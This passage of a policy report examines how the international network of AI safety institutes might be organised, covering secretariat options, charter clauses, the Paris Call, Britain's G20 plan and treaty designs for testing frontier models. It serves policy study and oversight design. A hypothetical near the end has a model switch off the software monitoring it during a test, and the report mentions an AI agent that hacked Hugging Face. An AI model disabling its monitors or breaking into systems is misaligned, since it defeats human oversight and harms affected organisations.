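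The difficulty is choosing how to measure contributions. Britain would have about eight votes for each American one if votes were based on budget. If they were based on leadership of the joint tests, Britain and Singapore would have the most, because they helped lead all three while the United States helped lead only the pilot. The United States would probably have the most if the measure were influence on the written guidance. Members could argue for a long time about the formula, and each would have reason to prefer projects that earned it votes.

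The proposal would give governments a reason to fund their institutes properly. But it would also reduce the influence of members like Kenya.

### Who would host the staff

*Safer together* compares possible hosts for the secretariat without choosing one. It gives the secretariat many tasks, including admitting members, drafting terms of reference, raising money, aligning research agendas and representing the network abroad. The table lists the paper's options alongside the other two designs.

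| Feature | Adan and colleagues | CSIS | *Safer together* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host | The leading institutes, jointly | No secretariat proposed | Members in turn, one country, or a body such as the OECD or UN |
| Funding | Voluntary at first, perhaps by formula later | No common budget proposed | Could be in proportion to GDP under an international host |
| Staff | British and American posts, plus one to three rotating members | Not specified | Number not specified |
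| Decisions | Core members vote | Influence in proportion to contributions | Not specified |
| Membership test | An established institute, for core members | Minimum expertise and capacity | Clear criteria, left to members |
| Confidential results | Secure channels, but no network-wide access to unreleased models | Warns of legal limits on sharing | Protocols for sharing data after incidents |

Like the network, the AI summits began without permanent staff, and a later proposal addressed this. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) recommended a small permanent team that would work with a larger one from each host country. Henry de Zoete, who now directs the British institute that coordinates the network, was one of the memo's four primary authors, although it warns that not every author agrees with every recommendation. Eighteen months later the summits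 still had only an ad hoc secretariat, according to a 2026 publication with the same title (Velasco, Schuler and colleagues), which repeated the call for a more durable one.

#### One member as coordinator

Britain's present role as coordinator is the cheapest arrangement. Its institute already has specialists who understand the work, and it led the drafting of the first joint guidance in only about five months. *Safer together* warns that other members may see a single host as biased. The host's own interests can also conflict with its role as coordinator. In September 2026, the White House reportedly asked developers to keep new models from British testers. Britain would have found it awkward to organise a joint protest while its minister was quietly negotiating to regain access.

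#### A rotating secretariat

Rotation would share the work and influence more fairly, and each host could bring its own expertise. But with one-year terms there would be ten handovers in a decade, and the network could lose records, contacts and momentum at each one. An institute with only two or three people to spare might have to stop testing while it was in charge. The G20 reduces the problem with a "troika", in which the previous, current and next hosts work together. The network could do the same by naming each coordinator a year in advance.

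#### Permanent staff at the OECD

Staff at the OECD would keep their jobs when a member's government changed. The organisation also has relevant experience, since it already collects developers' reports under the Hiroshima Process. *Safer together* predicts that an international host would provide legal immunity and steadier funding, but would also make decisions more slowly, focus less on the most advanced models and find it harder to work with developers.

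Kenya and Singapore do not belong to the OECD. This need not exclude them, because the OECD also serves as the secretariat of the Global Partnership on AI, which has non-OECD members. China is not a member of the OECD either, which could matter more if the network ever wanted to include Chinese institutions. Velasco and colleagues note that countries may distrust a secretariat hosted by an organisation they do not belong to.

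The cost would be small under any of these arrangements. Suppose five staff cost £150,000 each, or £750,000 a year. If the members split this equally, each would pay £75,000, or about 0.1% of the British institute's planned budget for 2026/27. A formula based on GDP would be harder to agree on. The American economy accounts for nearly half of the members' combined GDP, so the United States would owe roughly £350,000, or $470,000. That is almost 5% of the American centre's budget, and Congress might object to paying the largest share of an international body it does not control.

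A permanent team of two or three people, working under a coordinator who changes every two years, would probably be the best compromise. The team could keep records, prepare meetings and help new members without seeing confidential test results. It would not matter much whether the team worked at the OECD or at one of the institutes, as long as all the members could choose its head.

### What a charter would contain

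These designs raise most of the questions that members would have to answer in a charter, though none is a draft charter. The rules in the table illustrate how members might answer those questions.

| Clause | Question | Possible rule |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Does the network run tests or only write guidance? | At least one joint test a year |
| Membership | How can Germany or another country join? | A published test of capacity, then a vote of core members |
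| Decisions | Can one member block the others? | Consensus to change the charter; members opt in to projects |
| Coordinator | How long is the term, and who comes next? | Two years, with a successor named a year ahead |
| Money | Who pays for common staff? | A small equal fee, with a waiver for poorer members |
| Classes of information | What do members share without being asked? | A published list for each class |
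| Warnings | When must a member tell the others about a danger? | A short notice within a fixed time, or a written reason for silence |
| Confidentiality | Who may see a warning, and what may they do with it? | Named officials with secure systems; no publication without the sender's consent |
| Access to models | May one government obstruct another's tests? | No requests to developers to withhold models from members |
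| Exit and suspension | What happens when a member leaves or breaks the rules? | It receives nothing new but must still protect old secrets |

The clause on classes of information could draw on a detailed proposal by a researcher at King's College London. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, asks whether a piece of information includes a company's secrets, and whether it could help someone to build more powerful AI or cause harm if it leaked. The answers sort the information into classes:

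- Share by default: lessons about running an institute, testing software, standards for evaluation and risk management, and definitions of an AI incident.
- Decide case by case: early research, detailed test methods, forecasts of risks and capabilities, and results on models that are already public.
- Keep from the network for now, but perhaps share with trusted allies: results on unreleased models, access to those models, their weights, and reports of cyberattacks on developers.

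Members already share much of the default class, such as the British and Singaporean testing software, so a charter that covered only that class would change very little. The restricted class contains the findings that other governments would most need and could not get any other way.

Thurnherr gives good reasons to keep the class restricted: developers might otherwise stop cooperating, safety research can reveal how to make a model more capable, and the methods for drawing out a dangerous ability can help an attacker use it. Adan and colleagues advised against giving the whole network access to unreleased models, partly because some members have weaker cybersecurity and partly because the EU's representative is a regulator.

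Sharing a report with a larger group is riskier because each additional reader could leak it. Suppose each official who sees the report has a 1% chance of leaking it, independently of the others. If five officials in one allied country see it, the chance of at least one leak is about 5%. If five officials in each of nine countries or institutions see it, the chance is about 36%. The 1% is invented, but the calculation shows why a government might trust every other member and still not want to tell them all.

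A charter also needs some way to encourage compliance. Companies in other industries use information-sharing centres to warn each other about security threats. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, suggests that an equivalent for AI could charge fees, give members different levels of access and make some benefits conditional on reporting incidents. Under a similar rule, a network member that withheld its findings would stop receiving other members' findings.

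Such a rule would work badly if the members had little to offer one another. Britain and the United States have the most to report and lose the least if the others stop sharing, while Kenya depends on other members' results but may have few of its own. A fairer rule would reward different kinds of contribution, such as checking AI models' answers in Kiswahili, but it would still put little pressure on Britain and the United States, whose findings matter most.

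### A dangerous finding, day by day

A hypothetical case shows how the clauses would work together. The British institute is testing an unreleased American model with its safeguards off three weeks before launch. The model finds a way to break into software that hospitals use in all ten members' territories.

- Day 1: The institute repeats the test, because a mistake in the test environment could have caused a false alarm.
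- Day 2: It tells the developer, which can repair the model or delay the launch. It also tells Britain's cybersecurity officials, who contact the company that makes the hospital software.
- Day 3: It classifies the finding. The full report contains the developer's secrets and a working method of attack, so it belongs in the restricted class.
- Day 4: It sends the method to Canada and Australia through Five Eyes channels. All the other members receive a two-sentence warning to expect an urgent update to the hospital software and to install it before a certain date.
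- Days 5 to 21: The software company releases the update, and the members' governments help hospitals install it.
- After the launch: The institute decides how much of the full report to share more widely, now that the model is public and the hospitals are safer.

Under present arrangements, the institute could stop after day 3. Kenyan hospitals would receive the update eventually, but nobody would have told their government that it was urgent.

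The short warning makes the charter workable, because members don't have to choose between sharing everything and sharing nothing. Thurnherr admits that her categories are broad and recommends dividing them further. An attacker who obtained even a two-sentence warning would still know which software to study, so the institute might wait to send it until the update was ready, or at least until the software company had confirmed the flaw.

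Three obstacles could still prevent the warning. The developer might argue that its agreement with the institute forbids the warning, so members would have to add a clause allowing warnings to their agreements with developers before the charter could work. The EU AI Office might feel obliged to investigate the developer once it heard of the danger. The charter could limit members to using warnings for protection, not enforcement, but the office may not be free to promise that. The White House might object, and Britain would have to weigh the safety of foreign hospitals against its access to the next American model.

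If Britain decided not to issue a warning, the charter would require it to give a written reason. Britain is currently the coordinator, so it would presumably collect such reasons itself. A secretariat would therefore be useful for more than administration, because somebody outside the British government would at least know that a warning was overdue.

The decision would be much easier with an open-weight model. If the Japanese institute found the same ability in a Chinese model that anyone could download, there would be no access agreement to protect and no launch to delay, and attackers might already be using the model. The institute should warn every member at once but withhold the exact method. The warning clause could therefore have two deadlines, perhaps 24 hours for public models and several days for unreleased ones.

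*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) proposes a broader cross-border network that would monitor advances in AI, share information and give early warning of risks. The proposal is modeled partly on the UN's climate panel and the International Atomic Energy Agency. The institutes could provide some of the evidence for such a system. But regular assessments of where the technology is heading would not settle how to respond to a particular finding about a model three weeks before its launch.

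### Would the designs fix the network's weaknesses?

The risk from changes of government was clear from the beginning. In 2024, the Centre for Future Generations identified elections and uncertain funding as threats to the institutes, although it left the design of the network to later work. During the network's first meeting, two weeks after Trump's election, the American trade association SIIA pointed out that the future of the US institute, the network's first chair, was unclear.

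Adan and colleagues' secretariat would have given only partial protection. One of its two permanent members would have been the American centre, which has since changed its name twice and lost two directors within months. The British member would have had to keep the secretariat going, roughly as Britain has kept the network going without one. CSIS's proposal is better in one respect, because a member that stopped contributing would gradually lose influence and others could take over. Permanent staff at the OECD would offer the most continuity, as long as governments kept paying for them.

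None of the designs would do much about unequal budgets, but a common fund could reduce their effects. Adan and colleagues suggested using one to help poorer members join working groups. If the fund paid for two extra staff at a small institute, for example, that institute could help design a joint test instead of only supplying translations. CSIS's weighted votes would make the effects of unequal budgets worse unless members gave local knowledge as much weight as money.

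The lack of a duty to share information is the hardest weakness to fix. Adan and colleagues wanted secure channels like those that the Financial Action Task Force, which fights money laundering, helps national financial investigators to use. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) also argues that the institutes will need secure systems for exchanging information. It adds that developers could benefit from a common system too, because they do not want to provide the same evidence to several institutes in different forms. But secure channels do not oblige anyone to share information. Only the warning clause addresses that problem, and a government could still ignore the clause if the charter was not a treaty.

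### The case for staying informal

The best argument against a charter is that the network has worked quickly without one. The members ran their pilot test before they had met as a network. If ten governments had first negotiated voting rights and contributions, they might still have been doing so when the Trump administration took office, and the new administration might never have signed.

Informality also suits technical staff. A tester in Singapore can ask a colleague in London why their scores differ without involving either country's foreign ministry. If every exchange might count as a formal notification, lawyers would want to check it, and staff might write more carefully.

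The network's low profile has probably also helped keep the United States in it, despite the White House's opposition to global AI governance. A charter that imposed duties on members would need approval from more senior officials, who might decide to leave the network instead. Velasco and colleagues similarly argue that governments' commitment to the summits matters more than any particular structure, and that formal rules introduced too early could weaken that commitment.

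However, they suggest that the summits may owe some of their success to the host countries' leaders. The network has no such leaders to push it forward. If its members lose interest, it can publish less and few people outside the field will notice. Its low profile protects it from hostile politicians, but also makes it less likely that anyone will ask why it has not announced a joint test since July 2025.

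Speed is also a better argument for joint tests and guidance than for sharing information. Two years after its launch, the network still has no published procedure for warnings. Developers compete for customers, yet they have reached an information-sharing agreement through the Frontier Model Forum. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) notes that the forum announced the agreement in March 2025 and has made very few details public. The arrangement is voluntary, so it is hard to tell how much the companies share. Still, it suggests that such an agreement can be reached without a treaty or full publicity.

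Trust between technical staff has limits too. It did not prevent the White House's request in September 2026, and it disappears when people leave, as the American centre's directors did.

The members could adopt a short charter in stages and keep most of the advantages of informality. They could publish the coordinator's term and an admission procedure almost immediately, since neither would require anyone to share anything. Next, they could test the warning procedure with an invented finding and time each institute's response. The duty to warn could then apply only to members that chose to accept it, just as nine of the ten supported the research agenda on synthetic content.

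If the United States stayed out, the other nine members could still warn one another about what they found in American models. But they would not receive the American centre's findings, and Britain would risk its access to new models each time it sent a warning that the US government opposed.

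## A mandate from heads of government

A prime minister could decide to risk Britain's access to American models to warn other governments, but the head of an institute could not. In November 2026 several leaders signed the Paris Call, a declaration that recognises the network by name but gives it no definite task, deadline or money. Britain also plans to seek a wider agreement when it chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. That plan gives the UK institute a clearer job but needs the support of an American president who opposes global rules for AI.

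### What a leaders' declaration can do

Leaders who sign a declaration can give the network work by telling their own officials to carry it out, because the network's members are government bodies. If leaders wanted a joint test every year, for example, each would instruct the responsible ministry to find the staff and money, and the leaders could ask for the results at their next meeting. The network's mission statement limits institutes to their existing mandates, but a government can often widen a mandate without a new law.

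The network began with a mandate from heads of government. At Bletchley in November 2023, 28 countries and the EU agreed to support a network of scientific research on the safety of the most advanced AI, according to the UK government's *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023). Leaders backed the more specific Seoul Statement in May 2024, and the network first met that November.

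In April 2009, after the 2008 financial crisis, G20 leaders took the more ambitious step of setting up the Financial Stability Board, again without a treaty. The board recommends financial rules and reviews how countries apply them, but each government has to put the rules into its own law.

Leaders cannot use a declaration to create legal duties for developers, spend money that their parliaments have not approved, or commit countries that did not sign, and their successors can ignore it. Even a sincere declaration may achieve little if nobody is assigned to carry it out. For example, it was unclear who should write the shared risk thresholds promised in Seoul, and the network has never published any. The network's first meeting, by contrast, had a host and a date.

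### Who signed the Paris Call

Emmanuel Macron, the French president, held a meeting of about 50 leaders, company executives and researchers on 9 November, many of whom joined by video. The meeting ended with the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Official lists of the signatories differ.

| State | Canadian list | Dutch list | Has its own seat in the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada, France | Yes | Yes | Yes |
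| Bahrain, Finland, Netherlands, Norway | Yes | Yes | No |
| Japan, United Kingdom | No | Yes | Yes |
| Sierra Leone | No | Yes | No |

Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026) reports the Canadian list, which has six states. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published on 10 November, lists nine and gives 9 November as the date they all signed.

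The Dutch text is the latest official one with a full list, but its nine states are exactly France and the eight others whose leaders attended, according to the French presidency's communiqué in ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). Dutch officials may therefore have listed the participants instead of the signatories. Most press reports, including one from 2 December, list six states, although Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* counts Japan among the supporters. Six signatures are certain, while those of Japan, Sierra Leone and the UK remain unconfirmed.

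Only two to four of the network's ten members therefore signed, and it is unclear whether its coordinator was among them. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the meeting, but the United States did not sign. Neither did China, Google or Meta, according to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026). The list of participants included no official EU representative (Al Bayan, *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي*).

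The companies that signed the Call include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI. The French presidency described it as the first declaration of its kind to include commitments from AI companies, although developers had already made safety commitments at the Seoul summit. The Call remains open to new signatories.

### What the Call asks of the network

No clause in the Call sets a date or a budget. Some clauses assign responsibility, but usually to a broad group such as "policy makers" or "developers".

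| Clause | Wording | Who has to act | Still to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common framework for evaluation and risk management | Signatories are "committed" to it | Policy makers, researchers and developers | Who writes it |
| The network | Signatories "recognize" the role it "can play" | Nobody in particular | Which tasks it should take on |
| Findings in a standard format | Signatories "agree to publish" them | All signatories | The format, and which findings are sensitive |
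| Shared public repository | Signatories agree to create it | Nobody in particular | Who hosts it and pays for it |
| Independent evaluation | Developers "commit" to support it "where appropriate" | Developers | Which evaluators, and how much access |
| Incident reporting | Signatories "recognize the value" of strengthening it | Governments and companies | Which incidents count, and who receives the reports |

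#### The framework and the network's role

The common framework would cover risk management, the loss of human control over AI, and dangerous misuse, including cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The network's joint guidance on automated tests is much narrower, so the network would have to expand its work greatly to write the framework.

But the signatories did not ask it to. They recognised that existing networks, including this one, can help in "making evaluation methods and results more comparable and accessible" to countries in different regions. The mention of results is useful because members have so far worked mostly on methods and have no published arrangement for relying on one another's findings. The leaders of at least six members had not signed, so the signatories could not have ordered the whole network to act and could only start the work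 themselves and invite the others to join.

#### The standard format and the repository

Publishing findings in a standard format would make models easier to compare. A useful entry might give the model's name and version, whether its safeguards were on, the number of tasks and attempts, and the score with its margin of error. Before agreeing on a format, members must decide how flexible a template for evaluation reports should be.

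The repository could contain red-teaming protocols, benchmarking tools, risk assessments and the results of stress tests. Some of this would be easy to provide, such as links to the ready-made evaluations that accompany the UK institute's Inspect software. Test results would be harder to provide. The network could contribute results from its joint tests immediately, but the reports on the two larger ones do not link scores to named models, so a database of such results would show how well the tests worked but not which model was safer.

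The signatories also did not define "non-sensitive", so a government could use a broad definition to withhold embarrassing findings as well as dangerous ones. The repository would lack any findings about American models that the American centre had made but could not publish.

#### Incident reporting and access

The clause on incidents comes closest to a procedure for warnings. It covers serious cyber incidents, cases where people lose control of an AI system, and "other material precursor signals of serious harm". A finding that an unreleased model could break into hospital software would probably count as such a signal, even if nobody had used the model in an attack. Governments would share this information with one another and with companies.

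However, the signatories accepted no duty to report. They recognised the value of improving existing arrangements and of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". Members are therefore in about the same position as before the Call, except that some leaders have now agreed that the subject deserves attention.

The developers' promise to support independent evaluation is equally cautious. It applies where appropriate and proportionate to the risk, and must be consistent with "existing practices and arrangements". A developer that already works with the British and American institutes could therefore keep this promise without giving any other institute a model.

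The promise to build shutdown mechanisms is broader because it also covers models that developers are training or using internally. An institute could check such a mechanism by asking the developer to trigger it during a test, but the Call does not give institutes the right to request this.

### Whether the Call has teeth

CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the Call can't be enforced, Stanciuc reports. The text has no penalties and sets no shared limits on how much risk a developer may take. The French communiqué also lacked a timetable, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026).

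CeSIA had wanted governments to do something more specific. During the UN General Assembly in September, it had joined two other organisations in urging countries to limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little or no human involvement (AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026)). The Call does not mention the practice. AI Safety Connect, which published the September statement with CeSIA, is nevertheless on the Canadian list of the Call's signatories, so the two groups apparently disagreed about whether a weak declaration was worth supporting.

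Florian Martin-Bariteau of the University of Ottawa made a similar criticism. He told Global News that he had nothing against the contents, but that such agreements fail without regulators and people to follow them up.

Nobody can enforce the Call, as its critics say, but penalties would have required national laws or a treaty, and leaders could not have produced either at a one-day meeting. A fairer complaint is that the signatories left out commitments they could have made. They could have written, for example, that France would host the repository and that their institutes would agree on a format by March 2027 and publish their first results by June. These commitments would not have been legally binding either, but anyone could have checked in June whether they had been kept. By early December no government appeared to have announced a host or a date.

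### Britain's plan for the G20

Andy Burnham told the UN General Assembly on 22 September that AI would be "at the heart" of Britain's G20 presidency. He wanted to agree "a single set of global principles and standards" to provide transparency and access and make AI development safe, according to NDTV's *UK To Put AI At Heart Of Its G20 Presidency In 2027*. He modelled this on the G20's response to the 2008 crisis, when small working groups settled principles that each country then put into practice, according to ABC Color's *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU para proteger "infraestructuras críticas"* (2026).

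The G20's membership suits this purpose better than that of the Paris group, because it includes China and eight of the network's ten members (all except Kenya and Singapore). But the comparison with 2008 is optimistic, because most large economies already had financial regulators that could apply new rules, whereas many G20 countries have no institute able to test an advanced model.

Burnham gave more detail to a parliamentary committee on 30 November. He wants leaders to agree a "Manchester Compact" at their summit on 27–28 November 2027. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists its four principles:

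- Humans can tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI benefits the public, and its dangerous abilities stay out of the wrong hands.

The first three overlap heavily with the Paris Call. The main difference is in the follow-up, because Burnham has told the UK institute to publish details of new international standards for discussion before the G20's next meeting, in Miami. Burnham has also offered the institute's expertise to other countries and to developers that want an independent evaluation.

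The institute supplied much of the reason for the plan too. In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, its directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), warned that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it, though they were "highly uncertain" about this. They found no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. If they are right, the timetable is a problem, because the summit is a year away. Burnham acknowledged that the world could not wait that long to act.

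Downing Street did not mention the network in its announcement, even though Britain coordinates it and the institute will write about the same subjects. The institute could save time by starting from the network's guidance, which other members have already accepted. If it writes separate standards, small institutes will have one more document to follow. Britain's term as coordinator seems to cover only 2026, so another member could be running the network while Britain runs the G20. Extending the term until the Manchester summit would make it easier to connect the network with the G20.

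The British part of the work has some funding. 10 Downing Street says the Budget includes another £500 million for testing advanced AI, for cyber defences and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils. The announcement assigns none of it to the network or to other countries' institutes.

### The American objection

Donald Trump has said he would resist attempts to rein in what he calls "super intelligence", which LBC identifies as a likely source of conflict with Burnham's plan. Vice-President Vance had already objected to strict regulation at the Paris summit in February 2025, arguing that excessive regulation could kill a growing industry and that international rules should encourage AI rather than strangle it (PressAfrik's *déclaration commune de 61 États sur la nécessité d'une IA «éthique»*). Sixty-one countries, including China, signed that summit's declaration. Britain and the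 United States refused, with Britain citing its national interest, so Britain's position has since changed considerably.

The G20 works by consensus, so the United States can block a text or insist on a weaker one. *How the UK should push for safer AI* (Krasodomski, 2026), written for the London think tank Chatham House, argues that Britain needs both the United States and China on board.

The White House has let the American centre help write the network's guidance, so it might accept the part of the plan that sets standards for running a reliable test, especially if they reduced costs for American companies. A duty to let independent experts check unreleased models would be much harder to agree on. Japan may also want some freedom in how it oversees models. After the Paris meeting, its prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, supported closer technical cooperation but said countries could take different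 approaches to oversight.

Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, is preparing for an agreement that not every country joins. He welcomed Burnham's plan on 1 December. The next day, after a cyberattack on Canadian government networks, he said Canada would work through the G7, the G20 and smaller coalitions, according to ABC Color's *Carney pide coordinación internacional ante los ciberataques con herramientas de IA* (2026). He acknowledged that Washington had a different position but pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic supported such efforts. He expects to know by about June 2027 whether the main AI powers can agree on safety measures.

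A coalition could agree on stronger commitments than the whole G20, and American developers could sign up to them voluntarily, as some did in Paris. But the developers' support may not be enough if the US government objects. In September, the White House reportedly asked companies including OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers.

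## Treaty proposals built on national institutes

Unlike a declaration, a treaty could oblige governments to have models tested and to stop the development of any that failed. Researchers have published several designs since 2023. One would have national institutes test the models, while the others rely on a new international body or leave testing to each country. None seems close to adoption. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* described international proposals of this kind as still at "the conceptual or early negotiation stage".

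### The scientists' letter of October 2026

On 13 October 2026 about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for an international body to set standards for containing AI systems that can carry out cyberattacks and to keep a registry of serious security incidents. They wanted the registry to become public eventually. They argued that voluntary commitments were not enough, according to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026). The main American developers had recently signed a White House safety accord that had no formal means of enforcement.

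The most specific demand is that developers should at first "air-gap" their most advanced models, or cut them off from outside networks. An air gap would probably have stopped the OpenAI agent that hacked Hugging Face that summer. It would also make outside testing harder, because an institute could no longer send prompts over the internet. The institute would have to send staff to the developer or run the model on its own secure computers.

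Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, had told Reuters a few days earlier that the AI Act was enough to deal with rogue AI systems. That is doubtful, since the Act may not cover a model that is still in testing.

As reported, the letter does not say whether the new body would need a treaty or what part the institutes would play. The body would decide how well developers must secure a model, but nobody would have the power to decide that a model was too dangerous to build. The treaty designs all try to give somebody that power, or at least to make governments use it.

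### Five designs

Most of the designs apply only to models trained with a large amount of computation (compute), measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single calculations. Compute is a rough guide to how capable a model will be, and it is fairly easy to monitor because large training runs need thousands of specialised chips.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes the treaty design that relies most on institutes. Institutes would set the compute threshold, test every model above it during training, and judge whether the risks were acceptable. If an institute judged the risks unacceptable, its government would have to make the developer pause.

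*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an international organisation that would check countries instead of companies. It would certify that a country's oversight met international standards, and the country would license its own developers. Certified countries could then ban imports of goods made using AI from uncertified countries. GovAI's *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* compares the organisation to the existing bodies for civil aviation and shipping.

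*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes an organisation that would set standards, help countries apply them and perhaps monitor compliance. Monitoring could range from self-reporting, as in the Paris climate agreement, to more intrusive inspections of large data centres.

In *Taking control* (2023), Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil proposed a stricter system with two thresholds. Development above the lower threshold would need a review, and only a single multinational laboratory could continue development above the higher one. Their draft treaty, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), would also require each government to prepare and test a plan for halting a dangerous training run.

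The most detailed text is a draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has warned for years about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. The draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would ban large training runs, possibly for decades. A council initially made up of the United States and China would govern the agreement.

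| Design | What triggers a duty | Who tests | Who checks the tester | After a failed test | How states are held to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scholefield and colleagues | Training above a threshold set by institutes | Institutes or other public bodies | Not specified | State makes the developer pause | Monitoring of chips and data centres; no stated penalty |
| Trager and colleagues | Training above 10²⁴ FLOP | Left to each country | International organisation certifies the country | Presumably no licence | Trade restrictions on uncertified countries |
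| Ho and colleagues | Standards for advanced models | Left open | International organisation, perhaps with inspections | Left open | Import limits; access to technology as a reward |
| Miotti and Wasil | Training above either of two thresholds | Reviewers certified by the multinational laboratory | The laboratory | State halts the run | An international body for monitoring and enforcement |
| Scher and colleagues | Approval above 10²² FLOP; ban above 10²⁴ | Central technical body | The US and China, each with a veto | The body orders a pause | Sanctions and, as a last resort, force |

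Scholefield and colleagues found proposed compute thresholds ranging from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a 10,000-fold difference. They leave the choice of figure to the institutes. Like most of the writers they reviewed, they accept compute as the best first filter. Miotti and three co-authors, for example, preferred it to parameter count in *A Narrow Path* (2024) because it is easier to monitor.

Any fixed compute threshold would become less useful over time, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the amount needed falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁵ FLOP today would take about 10²⁴ in just over two years. Miotti and Wasil propose that governments meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the threshold, while other researchers want a review every couple of months. Institutes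 could review it faster than diplomats, which is a good reason to give them the job.

### One model, from notice to decision

To illustrate the institute-based treaty, suppose an American developer plans to train a model with 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP over 80 days, and the institutes have set the threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP.

The American institute might first hear of the model from the company that runs the data centre. Scholefield and colleagues want cloud providers to verify their customers' identities and report how much compute those customers use. They do not mention a separate notice from the developer, though the treaty would probably need one. A cloud provider's report of compute already used might arrive after the model has crossed the threshold, and a developer with its own data centres would in effect be reporting on itself.

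While the model trains, an accredited private firm checks how well the developer protects it from theft and whether managers take safety seriously. The institute tests the model at intervals the institute has approved, with at least partial access to the model's internal workings. If the institute wants a test at the threshold and each time the compute doubles after that, the tests fall on days 10, 20, 40 and 80.

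This timetable is tight. Suppose each test takes two weeks. If training continues during the tests, the first result arrives on day 24, after the second test has begun, and the last on day 94. If training stops for each test, the institute never falls behind, but the process takes 136 days. Scholefield and colleagues do not say which they prefer. Developers would surely prefer the faster schedule, but an institute might then discover a dangerous ability only after the model had become even more capable.

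The institute may also ask for a safety case, a structured argument that the risks are below a certain level. One goal of American nuclear regulation, for example, is that a new reactor should have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of core damage each year. The institutes have no comparable figure for AI, so they would have to decide what "unacceptable risk" means before they could apply the treaty consistently.

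During the test on day 40, the model switches off the software monitoring it. The institute concludes that humans might lose control of a finished version and reports this to the US government, which must then make the developer pause. The other institutes would probably have to rely on the American result. Scholefield and colleagues expect institutes to recognise one another's evaluations, because the most sensitive tests may be possible only in the model's home country.

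Scholefield and colleagues are vague about how a pause would work. Their summary gives the international network of institutes the authority to pause development, but their detailed recommendations leave enforcement to governments. They also do not specify how a developer could appeal, what would end the pause, or what would happen if the British and American institutes disagreed.

Scholefield and colleagues also name no penalty for a government that ignores a failed test. Their design includes inspections and monitoring of chip sales and energy use, so other countries might notice that training had continued, but each would have to decide for itself how to respond. Trade restrictions like those proposed by Trager and colleagues could provide a penalty. Scholefield and colleagues regard trade and a share in the benefits of AI as the most promising incentives for countries to take part.

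### The same model under the MIRI draft

The MIRI draft would prevent developers from training this model, because it needs 80 times the permitted compute. The limit is low by current standards. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model from early 2025, used about four times the limit. People could keep using existing models, but developers could not train new ones on that scale.

A smaller model, trained with 5 × 10²³ FLOP, would need approval, even though American companies already sell far larger ones. Before starting, the developer's government would have to report the run to the central technical body and give its staff supervised access to all training code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the data centre would check that the developer used only approved techniques. Both would have to agree in writing before training began, so an American company would need a Chinese official's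 consent. The technical body could ask for copies of the model during training and order a pause if it saw worrying abilities.

Scher and colleagues would slow cheating by requiring any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, a type of Nvidia chip, to operate in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s can perform about 1.58 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. At full speed they would take two years to reach the banned 10²⁴ FLOP, but only about a week to reach 10²², the level at which a run needs approval. The rule would therefore strongly deter the largest runs but do much less to ensure that developers report the smaller ones.

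Better training methods would weaken even that protection. If the compute needed to train a given model keeps falling to a third each year, then in a little over four years a developer could use 10²² FLOP to train a model that takes 10²⁴ today. For this reason the draft also bans research on more efficient training and faster AI chips, and allows inspectors to interview researchers. Scher and colleagues admit that such bans are "controversial and normally a bad idea". Their argument is consistent, since a limit on compute alone would gradually stop working, but their proposal would require far more intrusion than testing a few models a year.

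A more basic weakness of the draft is that it lets the two most powerful members block action against themselves. Any country can request an inspection of a suspicious site, and the host must allow access within 24 hours if the council approves. But the council acts by consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory or a finding that it had broken the agreement. Smaller countries would face real inspections, while the two leading AI powers would rely mainly on their own intelligence services to watch each other.

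### Institutes or a central agency

Many proposals would model a new body on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). For example, *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes a proposal by Robinson for a UN-convened agency that the United States and China would start by 2028. The IAEA's inspectors do not work for the country they inspect, which makes their findings easier for rivals to believe.

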